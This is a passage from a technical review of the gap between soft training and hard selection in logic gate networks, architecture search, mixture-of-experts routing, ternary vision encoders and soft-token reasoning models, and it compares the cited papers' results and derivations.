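Kim reports that hard selection without noise trained 30 to 76 times faster than soft training with noise, and says this directly contradicts another paper's claim that Gumbel noise speeds up training. But the two papers compare different pairs of methods.

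| | Yousefi and colleagues | Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Data | CIFAR-10 | MNIST, black and white |
| Network | 12 layers of 256,000 gates | 6 layers of 64,000 gates |
| Faster method | Hard with noise | Hard without noise |
| Slower method | Soft without noise | Soft with noise |
| Accuracy to reach | The soft method's best hard accuracy | 90% |
| Reduction in steps | 4.75 times | 30 to 76 times |

Both results could be true. Hard selection was faster in both papers, but neither headline figure isolates the effect of the noise. Yousefi and colleagues come closer in their ablation, where adding noise to soft training helped on CIFAR-10. Adding hard selection to the noise slowed training slightly, so hard selection is not always faster.

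Kim's figures also depend heavily on the low target of 90% on MNIST, which is far from the network's final accuracy of about 98%. Kim checked accuracy only every 500 steps, and hard selection had passed the target by about the first check at every temperature. The ratio of 30 to 76 is therefore a rough estimate of early progress and a poor guide to how long a network needs to finish training.

Kim's theory predicts that the number of steps a node needs to commit grows in proportion to the backward temperature, but in the experiments it stayed flat at 500. One likely reason is that the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used Adam, which rescales each gradient by its recent size and so largely cancels the factor 1/τ.

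### Architecture searches that sample operations

Architecture search offers a test in networks whose components have their own weights. *SNAS* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) used the DARTS search space but added Gumbel noise to the logits. It compared the supernet's validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that of the selected network, without retraining.

| Search | Supernet | Selected network, same weights | Change |
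|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 87.67% | 54.66% | −33.01 points |
| SNAS | 88.54% | 90.67% | +2.13 points |

Kim's overview lists SNAS among the methods that sample hard, but its forward pass is a noisy blend of all the operations. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search for End-to-end Speech Recognition via Straight-Through Gradients* (2020) notes that SNAS therefore takes as much memory and time as DARTS. Xie and colleagues harden the blend by steadily lowering the temperature to near zero. Their result shows that a soft method can also switch to hard selection without losing accuracy. The small gain after the switch may come from removing the noise, since the noise makes the supernet use a weaker operation in some passes.

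Besides noise and temperature, the two searches differ in how they remove edges. DARTS removes 6 of the 14 edges in each cell at the end, including edges that the supernet relied on. SNAS can drop edges during the search, using the zero operation and a penalty on the cost of the network, so the weights have already adapted to the smaller cell. Xie and colleagues attribute the accuracy drop in DARTS both to removing edges at the end and to architecture weights that don't clearly favor one operation.

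The SNAS network's 36-point advantage over the DARTS network with inherited weights disappeared after retraining. Its test error was then 2.98%, compared with 2.76% for DARTS.

SNAS cannot simply set its temperature to zero, because its gradient formula divides by the temperature. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *DSNAS*, avoid the division with a score-function gradient. Their method draws one operation per layer, runs only that one, and changes its probability according to

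(∂ log p/∂α) · δ · g

where p is the probability of the drawn operation, α its architecture parameter, g its output and δ the slope of the loss. The product δ · g is a first-order estimate of how much the operation contributes to the loss. On CIFAR-10, the forward and backward passes for one batch took 0.12 seconds instead of 0.72 with SNAS. Once the leading operation in a layer is far enough ahead, the method fixes it and stops drawing, because the draws would otherwise continue to disturb the other layers.

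Hu and colleagues compared networks taken straight from the search with retrained versions of the selected networks on ImageNet.

| Search | Straight from the search | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| ProxylessNAS | 62.6% | 74.6% |
| Single Path One-Shot | 68.2% | 74.3% |
| DSNAS | 74.4% | 74.3% |

Retraining didn't improve the DSNAS network, so its weights had already adapted fully to the selected operations. Hard selection alone doesn't guarantee this. Single Path One-Shot also runs one operation per layer throughout training, so it never switches from soft to hard, but its selected network still gained 6 points from retraining. A likely reason is that it samples all operations equally often, so its weights have to work equally for a huge number of architectures, whereas DSNAS increasingly trains the operations it will keep.

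GDAS also uses Gumbel noise to sample single operations, but Kim does not measure its gap. In Chen and Hsieh's tests, the curvature of GDAS's loss grew quickly, but its architectures did not get worse. This fits Kim's view that a hard forward pass can protect a network without flattening the loss.

*L2NAS* (Mills, Han and colleagues, 2021) avoids passing a gradient through the selection. A small neural network proposes a full set of logits, and argmax turns them into a hard architecture. The reward is 100 raised to the power of that architecture's accuracy, so an improvement from 90% to 95% raises it from 63 to 79. A second network learns to predict the reward that only the best 10% or fewer of such trials would exceed, and the first network adjusts its proposals to raise this prediction. Each batch trains the supernet's weights on a randomly drawn hard architecture.

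L2NAS never evaluates a blend, so it has no soft accuracy to calculate a gap from. But its candidates still share weights, which can make them hard to rank, as in the search by Gandhi and colleagues.

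## Does it help to harden a soft model step by step?

Gradual hardening usually helps, but elaborate schedules have not clearly worked better than simple ones. Training starts with soft mixtures, which give every component a gradient, and moves towards hard selection early enough for the rest of the network to adapt. Designers can lower the temperature, penalize mixture weights that are spread across components, fix some nodes to their top component while others keep training, or add a loss that penalizes differences between the soft and hard outputs.

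### Lowering the temperature

For the leading component, the gradient of a soft mixture contains the selection gap itself:

∂L/∂z_{i*} = −(δ/τ) · w_{i*} · (h − g_{i*})

This gradient goes to zero as the gap h − g_{i*} closes, whether or not the selected component is a good one. The losing components' gradients also go to zero, because their weights shrink exponentially as τ falls, which eventually outweighs the growth of the factor 1/τ.

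The table shows a node with two components, where the leader outputs 0 and the other outputs 1. The gradient columns give the size of each logit's gradient as a multiple of δ.

| τ | Gap, lead of 1 | Gradient, lead of 1 | Gap, lead of 0.1 | Gradient, lead of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.378 | 0.118 | 0.488 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.197 | 0.475 | 0.249 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.210 | 0.450 | 0.495 |
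| 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.071 | 0.401 | 0.961 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.269 | 1.97 |

With a lead of 1, cooling from τ = 2 to τ = 0.5 shrinks the gap and increases the gradient. Below τ = 0.5, both fall toward zero. With a lead of 0.1, the gradient is still growing at τ = 0.1. During slow cooling, or annealing, nodes with clear leads therefore stop learning first, while near-ties keep learning with increasingly large gradients. But a node with a clear lead stops learning even if that lead is for the wrong component.

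Annealing can almost completely close the gap between the soft model used in training and the hard model that is deployed. SNAS, an architecture search method, trained with a noisy mixture of operations and lowered the mixture's temperature to near zero. It lost no accuracy when it switched to single operations.

In mixture-of-experts models, annealing can serve as a warm-up for ordinary top-k training. *EvoMoE* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2021) calls this a dense-to-sparse gate. Its router adds Gumbel noise to the logits, divides them by a temperature τ, and runs every expert whose softmax weight exceeds 0.001. An expert can pass this threshold only if its noisy logit is within 6.9τ of the highest. This margin shrinks from 13.8 at the starting temperature of 2.0, where most experts run, to 2.1 at the final temperature of 0.3. After that, the model uses only the top expert for the rest of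 training.

In the language-modelling test, training lasted 200,000 steps. For the first 10,000, each layer had one shared expert, which the method then copied into 16 experts, setting a different part of the weights to zero in each copy. Annealing took the next 5,000 steps. The model therefore spent more than 90% of its training in the form used at inference, which gave it plenty of time to recover from the switch.

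The model that started dense reached a perplexity of 12.24, compared with 13.12 for a Switch Transformer of the same size. BASE Layer, which assigns tokens to experts by solving a balancing problem, reached 12.45 without a dense start, so most of the improvement over the Switch Transformer does not require one.

An ablation on translation separates the shared expert from the dense start. The scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

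| Training | English–German | German–English | English–French | French–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer | 28.4 | 34.6 | 39.1 | 38.2 |
| EvoMoE | 29.6 | 36.7 | 40.3 | 39.2 |
| Without the shared expert | 29.6 | 36.5 | 40.2 | 39.3 |
| Without the dense start | 28.7 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the dense start. Early on, the router hasn't learned which expert suits a token, and running most of the experts makes it possible to compare them. The dense steps take more computation, but in a separate language-modelling run the model still reached the same perplexity as the Switch Transformer with 1.42 times less computation.

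The exact temperatures made little difference in Miao and colleagues' tests, except at extreme settings such as a maximum of 1.0 or a minimum of 0.1. They attribute the trouble at low temperatures to widely varying gradients. This fits the table, where a few near-tied nodes receive large gradients and the others receive almost none.

### Penalizing undecided weights

An entropy penalty adds the entropy H of each node's weights to the loss, multiplied by a strength λ. At τ = 1, Rao and colleagues give its gradient as

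∂H/∂z_i = −w_i (ln w_i + H)

For the node with weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 on AND, OR and XOR, the entropy H is 0.832 and its gradients with respect to the logits are −0.283, 0.141 and 0.142. Gradient descent therefore raises the logit of AND and lowers the other two. The formula doesn't include the data or the components' outputs, so the penalty reinforces whichever component is ahead, regardless of why it is ahead.

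This gradient vanishes when one component has all the weight. It also vanishes when all the weights are equal, since ln w_i is then exactly −H, although Rao and colleagues state that the first case is the only one. Their search starts from equal weights, so the penalty can't make them unequal. In their pseudocode, a warm-up phase first trains the logits on the classification loss alone, which can give some operations more weight than others before the penalty is applied.

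After the warm-up, their method multiplies λ by 1.05 if entropy is falling more slowly than planned, and by 0.95 otherwise. It also deletes any operation whose weight drops below 0.02. Each deletion is a small hard selection, and the remaining operations can adapt before the next one.

*Discretization-Aware Architecture Search* measures how such a penalty affects the gap. The method applies one entropy term to the operations on each edge and another to the edges entering each intermediate map. Where a map should keep two edges, an extra term pushes the edge scores towards a total of two. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for cells that keep between three and six of their 14 edges.

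| Edges kept | Supernet accuracy | After hard selection | Gap in points | Error after retraining | DARTS error after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85.52% | 64.23% | 21.3 | 3.67% | 5.83% |
| 4 | 85.63% | 85.42% | 0.2 | 2.94% | 4.79% |
| 5 | 84.76% | 71.85% | 12.9 | 2.72% | 3.23% |
| 6 | 84.29% | 64.24% | 20.1 | 2.64% | 2.91% |

Without the entropy penalty, DARTS performed at chance level under all four selections. With it, the gap nearly disappeared in one case and remained large in the other three. A likely reason is that the penalty favors keeping a single edge per map, and the four-edge design keeps exactly one at each of the four intermediate maps. The other designs require two edges at some maps, or fewer than one per map. A penalty therefore has to push the model toward the shape of the final network, not just toward any firm choice.

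The penalty also has a cost. The supernet's own accuracy was 87.87% without it and 84% to 86% with it.

After retraining, the selected networks beat those from DARTS at every size, although they had 11% to 32% more weights. A small gap did not predict a low error. The four-edge network lost almost nothing in the switch but had a higher error than the six-edge network, which lost 20 points and had the lowest error, probably because of its additional edges.

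With the usual eight edges, the average error was 2.51%, compared with 2.76% for DARTS. But the method builds on PC-DARTS, a later variant whose error was already 2.57%, so the penalty may have contributed very little. Its timing mattered more: the error was 2.64% with a constant strength, 2.54% with a linear increase, and 2.78% with an exponential increase, which stays weak for most of the search.

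Chu and colleagues use a different penalty on the independent operation weights p_i of Fair DARTS:

−(1/N) Σ (p_i − 0.5)²

This term pushes every weight away from 0.5 and towards 0 or 1. Near 0.5 the push is weak, so weights can still change direction early in the search. When Chu and colleagues replaced the square with an absolute value, the push had the same strength everywhere, and the search settled on operations early and depended heavily on its starting point.

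Over seven searches, the squared penalty raised average accuracy from 97.33% to 97.46%, a gain slightly smaller than the standard deviation of 0.15 points among the searches without the penalty. It also produced smaller networks. Without the penalty, the weights were spread between 0 and 0.6.

The same penalty made ordinary DARTS worse. Its operations share a softmax, so pushing the weakest one's weight towards zero raises the weights of the others. Skip connections already had an advantage, and the penalty made them dominate faster. A penalty on undecided weights can therefore close the gap by making the network settle on a bad choice sooner.

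### Freezing nodes while others keep learning

Freezing replaces a node's blend with its top component for the rest of training. The frozen node stops learning, but the layers after it now receive its actual hard output and can adjust to it. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to prefer freezing over noise, which can only imitate the disturbance that hard selection causes.

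Their method freezes the convolutional layers of a logic gate network from the input towards the output:

1. Track the average entropy of the gate weights in the first layer that is still soft.
2. When the entropy has stayed within 0.0005 of its moving average for 200 steps, fix every neuron in that layer to its top candidate.
3. Continue training the later layers, and move on to the next convolutional layer.

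The last two layers, which are not convolutional, stay soft until the end. The rule freezes a layer when its entropy stops changing, whether or not that entropy is low, so some of the layer's neurons may still be blending when it freezes.

Freezing the layers from first to last lets the later layers adapt to each change. If a late layer freezes first, its inputs will change when the earlier layers harden, and its gates will no longer be able to adjust.

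Wang and colleagues compared this with fixed timetables on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Tiny network | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Soft until the end | 60.74% | 65.27% |
| Freeze a layer every 20,000 steps | 61.52% | 66.24% |
| Freeze a layer every 10,000 steps | 62.20% | 66.57% |
| Freeze when entropy stabilizes | 62.92% | 66.87% |

All three schedules helped. In the small network, the entropy rule beat the better timetable by 0.3 points, which is about how much repeated runs differed. Its main advantage is therefore that the designer has no timetable to tune.

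Freezing also speeds up training, by 1.8 times once four layers were frozen, because a frozen neuron evaluates one candidate instead of 16. The gap between the soft and hard models shrank with each additional frozen layer in a six-layer network, but freezing all the layers did not give the best accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that early freezing leaves the network too little capacity to learn.

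Gerlach tested whether it helps to choose when to harden each neuron separately. The resulting method, TaskFreeze, uses the first-order estimate of how the loss would change if a neuron switched to its top gate. Every 1,000 steps, it updates a running average of this estimate for each neuron. A negative average means the switch is expected to lower the loss, and TaskFreeze freezes the neuron once the average has been negative at three checks in a row.

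The comparison includes CAGE, Kim's method of hard selection with an adaptive backward temperature, and four other ways of reaching a hard network. EntropyFreeze freezes each neuron when its own entropy stabilizes, while GlobalFreeze freezes all neurons at once. LayerEntropyFreeze is the rule of Wang and colleagues, and FinalArgmax keeps the network soft until training ends.

The Compact networks follow the design of Wang and colleagues, in which each of a neuron's 16 candidates has its own gate and its own pair of inputs. Training periodically replaces losing candidates with newly drawn ones, and Gerlach tried both continuing and stopping the replacements once freezing began. The TreeLogicNets follow the convolutional design of Petersen and colleagues and have fixed wiring. The table gives the hard networks' test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

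| Method | Compact-S, redrawing continues | Compact-S, redrawing stops | Compact-M, redrawing continues | TreeLogicNet-S | TreeLogicNet-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaskFreeze | 66.25 | 65.93 | 69.34 | 60.76 | 71.31 |
| EntropyFreeze | 64.11 | 63.88 | 68.47 | 59.97 | 70.95 |
| GlobalFreeze | 66.41 | 66.12 | 69.26 | 60.50 | 71.15 |
| LayerEntropyFreeze | 64.10 | 65.99 | 67.67 | 60.63 | 71.44 |
| FinalArgmax | 64.63 | 64.63 | 67.67 | 59.29 | 70.49 |
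| CAGE | 63.32 | 64.11 | 68.23 | 59.98 | 71.05 |

TaskFreeze and GlobalFreeze both beat FinalArgmax in every case, by 0.7 to 1.8 points. They never differ from each other by more than 0.26 points, which is within the variation between runs for most of the networks. This implies that it matters little when each neuron is frozen. The step at which freezing began hardly mattered either. On Compact-S with redrawing, GlobalFreeze reached 66.27% when it froze the network after 200,000 of 600,000 steps, and 66.41% when it did so after 400,000.

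Gerlach concludes that the benefit comes from letting the network adapt to hard selection during continued training. This is hard to reconcile with the description of GlobalFreeze, because fixing every neuron would leave no trainable logits to adapt. Perhaps some layers kept learning, as the last two do in the method of Wang and colleagues. If not, the explanation for the near-tie would instead be that the extra soft training was useless or harmful.

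Redrawing also complicates the Compact results, because it resets a settled neuron's top weight to 0.9 and so keeps reintroducing some blending. If the FinalArgmax runs kept redrawing to the end, their gap may have been unusually large. TaskFreeze and GlobalFreeze gained 0.7 to 1.5 points on the TreeLogicNets, which don't have this problem.

Testing LayerEntropyFreeze with redrawing on is also unfair, because Wang and colleagues turn redrawing off before they freeze anything. With redrawing off, LayerEntropyFreeze scored 65.99% on Compact-S, level with TaskFreeze and GlobalFreeze, and had the highest score on TreeLogicNet-M.

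EntropyFreeze was the weakest of the freezing methods in three of the five columns. On Compact-S, it froze most neurons in the deeper layers early and left many in the first layer soft. This order should cause trouble, and accuracy was lower than with FinalArgmax. EntropyFreeze still helped on the other networks, so a poor order doesn't always cancel the benefit.

### Tying the soft network to the hard one

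The remaining approach compares the soft network with its own hard version during training and penalizes the difference. *Ternary Vision Encoders Without the Straight-Through Estimator* (Bhalani, 2026) combines this penalty with annealing and a staged schedule. The networks are image classifiers in which most deployed weights must be −1, 0 or 1 times a learned scale. Each of these weights is therefore a selection node with three components.

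Training keeps an ordinary number v for each weight. With a threshold d, and leaving out the scale, the soft weight is

s(v) = σ((v − d)/τ) − σ((−v − d)/τ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^{−x}). The first term is the share of the component 1, the second is the share of −1, and the rest belongs to 0. The hard weight is 0 if v lies between −d and d, and otherwise it is 1 or −1, according to the sign of v. For v = 0.2 and d = 0.1, the hard weight is 1. The soft weight is about 0.20 at τ = 0.5 and practically 1 at τ = 0.004.

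Two losses link the versions:

- **The commitment loss** is the squared difference between soft and hard weights. It applies only to layers where the average difference exceeds 0.08, so layers that have nearly settled are left alone.
- **The consistency loss** compares predictions. Every four steps, the network also runs with hard weights, and the loss measures how far the soft network's class probabilities are from the hard network's.

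The gradient of the consistency loss flows only through the soft network. If the soft version gives the right class a probability of 0.9 and the hard version gives it 0.6, the loss pulls the 0.9 down towards 0.6. Because the loss penalizes disagreement rather than the hard network's errors, the ordinary classification loss has to keep the shared solution accurate.

The largest model, a Swin-T transformer, trained for 450 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Its last stage became ternary at epoch 80, the stage before it at epoch 140, and the rest at epoch 200. This order, from output to input, is the opposite of the one Wang and colleagues use. This order can work because the converted stages are not frozen. All stages share one temperature, and Bhalani explains that a converted stage with its own lower temperature could not have adapted when another stage changed.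 The temperature then fell from 0.5 to 0.004, and from epoch 370 the network trained at 0.002.

The table shows the accuracy of the hard network as Bhalani added one component after another.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All layers ternary at once | 49.98% |
| Stages converted one after another | 51.42% |
| Also with the final annealing and hardening | 59.29% |
| Also with a penalty on large values of v | 59.90% |

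The final annealing and hardening contributed 7.9 points, far more than anything else. At τ = 0.5 the soft weights are almost proportional to v, so a network that stops there has hardly begun to use ternary weights. Staging alone added only 1.4 points. Bhalani argues that annealing becomes usable only once the stages are separate, but the table doesn't include annealing without staging, which would test this.

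The complete method matched a straight-through estimator trained with the same recipe, which reached 59.36% in a single run. An ordinary network without ternary weights reached 61.27%. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a convolutional network, the straight-through estimator reached 96.10% and the complete method reached 95.02%. Step-by-step hardening can therefore replace hard selection in the forward pass, but these results give no reason to expect higher accuracy.

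A gap of 0.6 to 1.2 points remained at the end of training. Bhalani never trained the network without the consistency loss, so the loss's effect on the gap is unknown.

Bhalani's attempt to restore the lost learning signal shows that the low-temperature dilemma is hard to resolve. The derivative of s(v) almost vanishes when v is far from a threshold. For v = 2, d = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, Bhalani puts it at about 10⁻⁹. The formula gives about 3 · 10⁻⁶, but either value is too small for useful learning. The repair divides the gradient by this derivative, or by 0.01 if the derivative is smaller. The 0.01 minimum applies to every settled weight, so all of them receive gradients 100 times as large as a straight-through estimator would give them. None of the ten runs with the repair produced a competitive model. The Swin-T network peaked at 55% accuracy and had fallen to 8% after 125 epochs of training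 with all its stages ternary.

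## Is a network with no gap the best hard network?

Closing the discretization gap does not guarantee the best hard network. A zero gap means that the hard network performs as well as the soft network it came from, but both may perform poorly. Yousefi and colleagues reduced the gap by 98%, but that doesn't establish how close their hard networks came to the best possible ones. A network can also lose accuracy in the switch and still end up with the best components. To separate the gap from the quality of the hard network, Gerlach compares the deployed network with the best hard network that has the same wiring and candidate gates.

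### Splitting the distance to the best hard network

Gerlach's comparison uses the risk, which is the expected loss on new data. Let R_soft be the risk of the trained soft network and R_hard the risk of the hard network that argmax makes from it. R\*_soft and R\*_hard are the lowest risks that any soft or hard network of this design could reach. Three gaps follow:

- training gap = R_soft − R\*_soft
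- relaxation gap = R\*_soft − R\*_hard
- discretization gap = R_hard − R_soft

When the three are added, R_soft and R\*_soft cancel, which leaves the discrete optimality gap:

R_hard − R\*_hard

The training gap is never negative. The relaxation gap is never positive, because a soft network can match any hard network by putting all its weight on single components. The discretization gap can have either sign, but the sum of the three gaps is never negative.

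Two example nodes show how the last two gaps can differ. Each has one component that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 1, and the loss is squared error. The first node has a target of 0.5 and blends the components equally. The second has a target of 0.4 and puts all its weight on the component that outputs 1.

| Node | Training gap | Relaxation gap | Discretization gap | Discrete optimality gap |
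|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 0.5, equal weights | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Target 0.4, all weight on 1 | 0.36 | −0.16 | 0 | 0.20 |

The first node's error rises by 0.25 when hard selection replaces the soft mixture, but no hard node could have a lower error. The second node's error stays at 0.36 after the switch, even though selecting the other component would lower it to 0.16.

Nobody can directly measure the discrete optimality gap of a realistic network, because that requires knowing the best hard network, and six layers of 64,000 gates allow 16^384,000 combinations. But any better hard network of the same design gives a lower limit on the gap. Kim's networks trained with hard selection and no noise have no selection gap, yet their accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied by 7.2 points with the backward temperature. The worst setting was therefore at least 7.2 points below the best accuracy the design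 allows.

The best hard network also depends on the wiring, which Gerlach's decomposition holds fixed. In *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks*, hard-trained networks with 100 layers and 1.2 million gates reached 48.73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random wiring, and 56.41% when each gate took one input from its own position in the previous layer and the other from the original image.

In one trained network of the second kind, 88.4% of the gates passed on the value from the previous layer unchanged. A deeper network of this kind can copy a shallower one by filling the extra layers with these gates, so added depth cannot make its best hard version worse. With random wiring, added depth could make the best hard version worse. The lower accuracy there could come from this, from poorer training, or from both.

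### A confident network that selects badly

Argmax may be unsafe even when every node has almost all its weight on one component and training has found the best possible soft network. Gerlach proves this by constructing a network like the one described earlier, in which many small errors add up.

Take 100 nodes, each of which chooses between a constant 0 and a constant 1. The network ignores its input and predicts 0.64 times the sum of the nodes' outputs. The label is 1 in 64% of cases and 0 in the rest, and the loss is squared error. The risk of a prediction p is then

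(p − 0.64)² + 0.2304

The second term is the variance of the label, 0.64 · 0.36, which no prediction can reduce. The best prediction is therefore 0.64. The proof has three steps:

1. Give every node a weight of 0.99 on 0 and 0.01 on 1. Each node outputs 0.01, the sum is 1 and the prediction is 0.64. No soft network can do better, so the training gap is zero.
2. Apply argmax. Every node now outputs 0, so the prediction is 0 and the risk rises by 0.64² = 0.4096.
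3. Set exactly one node to 1 and the others to 0. This hard network also predicts 0.64, so the relaxation gap is zero and the discrete optimality gap is 0.4096.

The same steps work for any number of nodes N above 2 if the weight on 1 is 1/N, and the excess risk is always 0.4096. As N grows, entropy therefore goes to zero at every node, but the hard network does not improve. The same is true of any other continuous measure of softness that is zero when a node puts all its weight on one option.

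The proof also works for losses other than squared error, as long as one constant prediction is best and another is worse. For example, if the loss is cross-entropy, the label is 1 in 90% of cases, and the network predicts 50% when all its nodes output 0, argmax raises the risk by 0.368.

The theorem shows that confidence doesn't guarantee a good hard network, but it isn't evidence against measuring the discretization gap. In the example, the training and relaxation gaps are both zero, so the discretization gap is itself 0.4096. Testing the network before and after the switch would reveal the problem. A poor hard network can have a zero discretization gap only if there is also a training gap, as in the second node of the table.

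Gradient descent can reach the solution in the proof. If all the nodes start with equal logits, they receive equal gradients, so their weights on 1 shrink together until they sum to 1. But many other solutions have the same soft risk, including one where a single node has all its weight on 1 and the other 99 have all theirs on 0. Argmax would leave that network unchanged.

In a trained image classifier, gates receive different inputs and different gradients, so such perfect symmetry is unlikely. Kim's softly trained networks at τ = 1 also add up thousands of gates for each class, yet ended with no measurable gap. Gerlach's theorem shows only what can happen, and the experiments do not measure how far trained networks are from the best hard ones.

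### Choosing components by their effect on the task

Instead of trusting the weights, a designer can select each component by its effect on the loss. Gerlach starts from an ideal procedure, the method of conditional expectations, which fixes the nodes one after another:

1. For each candidate at the current node, suppose that the network uses it and draws the components of all later nodes at random, with their trained weights as probabilities.
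2. Calculate the expected risk over these draws.
3. Fix the node to the candidate with the lowest expected risk and move on to the next node.

Before each choice, the expected risk is a weighted average of its values under the individual candidates. The lowest of these values cannot be above the average, so choosing that candidate never raises the expected risk. The finished network therefore does at least as well as networks drawn at random from the trained weights do on average, though it may not be the best hard network.

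In the 100-node example, the procedure finds the best network. Suppose all the earlier nodes are 0 and n nodes remain after the current one. Choosing 0 gives an expected sum of 0.01n, and choosing 1 gives 1 + 0.01n. The random variation is the same in both cases, so the better choice is the one whose expected sum is closer to 1. This is 0 when n is above 50, which is true for the first 49 nodes. The 50th node is a tie. If the procedure sets it to 0 as well, it then sets the 51st to 1 and the rest to 0.

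A real network has too many combinations to compute these averages. Gerlach's first simplification leaves the later nodes soft instead of drawing them at random. This introduces an error because the loss of an average prediction differs from the average loss, and the soft prediction can also differ from the average hard prediction. For example, suppose a node that outputs 0.335 feeds both inputs of an AND gate. The continuous AND outputs 0.335² = 0.112. If the node drew a single gate instead, both inputs would be the same bit, and AND would output 1 in 33.5% of draws.

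Even this simplification requires a separate test for every candidate. The last layer of the smaller Compact network has 80,000 gates with 16 candidates each, which makes 1.28 million tests. The removal test in architecture search can afford to try each operation because a cell has only 14 edges. For logic gates, Gerlach extends the first-order estimate described earlier from the top gate to every candidate k:

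S(k) = average over the data of δ · (g_k − h)

This score needs no further passes through the later layers, but it adds another error, which Gerlach bounds by

(M/2) · average of (g_k − h)²

where M limits how strongly the loss curves as the node's output changes. The bound grows with the square of the distance between the candidate's output and the blend.

### Why the score is better at judging than at picking

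The score can be used to predict the effect of switching a neuron to its argmax gate, or to choose a gate by taking the one with the lowest score. Gerlach tested both uses in the experiment described earlier, which switches one neuron at a time. The table shows rank correlations with the actual change in loss. A value of 1 means the predicted order of the neurons was exactly right, and −1 means it was exactly reversed.

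| Convolutional layer | Compact-S, entropy | Compact-S, score of argmax gate | Compact-S, lowest score | TreeLogicNet-S, entropy | TreeLogicNet-S, score of argmax gate | TreeLogicNet-S, lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.74 | −0.58 | 0.45 | 0.58 | −0.36 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.79 | −0.63 | 0.26 | 0.77 | −0.29 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.87 | −0.30 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.99 | −0.24 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

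For argmax gates, the score did better than entropy in every layer. For gates chosen using the score, the correlation was negative in six of the eight layers, so larger predicted improvements tended to go with worse results.

The picked gates are much further from the blend than the argmax gates. The median squared change in a neuron's output was 0.42 for the picked gates and 0.0000029 for the argmax gates, or changes of about 0.65 and 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score assumes that the loss changes linearly, which is a good approximation for a tiny step but not for one across most of the range. The score is also proportional to the step size, so choosing the lowest of 16 scores favours distant gates.

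In the 100-node network, for example, fixing the first node to 0 lowers the soft sum from 1 to 0.99, so the prediction is slightly too low. At the second node, the two candidates compare as follows.

| Candidate | Change in the node's output | Predicted change in risk | Actual change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (argmax) | −0.01 | +0.00008 | +0.00012 |
| 1 | +0.99 | −0.0081 | +0.3933 |

For the argmax candidate, the prediction has the right sign and roughly the right size. The other candidate still gets the better score, although it doubles the sum to 1.98 and takes the prediction far past its target.

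Gerlach also checked whether the score could pick well if it was limited to nearby gates. When Gerlach picked and evaluated the gates on the same validation images, the nearest picks often seemed to beat argmax. This advantage disappeared when Gerlach picked the gates on half of the images and evaluated them on the other half. The lowest of 16 noisy scores is often low partly by chance, and that part doesn't carry over to new images. Gerlach's freezing method therefore uses the score only for timing.

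The high correlations for argmax gates show that the effect of each small switch is predictable while the rest of the network stays soft, not that argmax selects the best gate. Finding a better combination of gates would require large changes at several nodes at once, and Gerlach leaves that problem open.

### Language models trained on blended tokens

Hard selection sometimes does no harm even though training used a blend. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To generate each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, and takes that token's embedding (the vector that represents it) as its next input. Each token choice is thus made by a selection node whose components are the embeddings.

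In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) trained models on blends instead. Each input in the chain of thought was the average of all token embeddings, weighted by the tokens' probabilities at a temperature of 0.5, plus random noise about a third as large as a typical embedding. They used reinforcement learning, which compares several attempts at a problem and reinforces those that reach the right answer. Without the noise, every attempt would follow the same chain of thought.

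They then ran each trained model both ways. In "hard" runs, the model always used the most probable token, and in "soft" runs, it used the blend without noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Model and training data | GSM8K, hard | GSM8K, soft | MATH-500, hard | MATH-500, soft | OlympiadBench, hard | OlympiadBench, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
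| Llama 3B, GSM8K | 77.2 | 74.5 | 43.5 | 42.0 | 18.9 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3B, MATH | 76.8 | 76.3 | 44.5 | 43.2 | 19.2 | 19.9 |
| Llama 3B, DeepScaleR | 77.9 | 77.5 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 21.0 | 18.4 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 82.6 | 81.6 | 44.7 | 44.3 | 17.9 | 17.1 |
| Qwen 3B, MATH | 82.9 | 82.9 | 54.7 | 54.7 | 24.3 | 23.1 |

Hard selection did better in 12 of the 15 comparisons and equally well in two, with an average advantage of 1.1 points. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between training runs, so the safest conclusion is that the switch did no harm.

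The result is less clear when the model draws its tokens at random. The first model in the table then solved 70.5% of the GSM8K problems per attempt, compared with 74.1% using noisy blends. But with 32 attempts per problem, it solved 97.9% at least once using random draws and 94.2% using noisy blends. The random draws used a temperature of 1, twice that of the blends. More variety can make a single attempt less reliable while raising the chance that at least one of 32 succeeds.

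Training on blends does not always produce the best hard model. Butt and colleagues also trained the same models on ordinary tokens, and they describe the two kinds of training as broadly comparable when each model gets one attempt using its most probable tokens. But the results differ by training dataset. The blend-trained models scored higher in all six comparisons after training on GSM8K, and lower in all nine, by 1.1 to 5.1 points, after training on the other two datasets.

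The largest advantage was on MATH-500, where the blend-trained Llama 8B scored 44.7% and the conventionally trained one scored 20.2%. The original model had scored 44.4%, so the difference arose mainly because conventional training made the model worse. With 32 random attempts per problem, the blend-trained models did better in 14 of 15 comparisons. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) similarly uses token mixtures to encourage exploration during training and ordinary tokens at inference.

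### A face restorer that selects from a codebook

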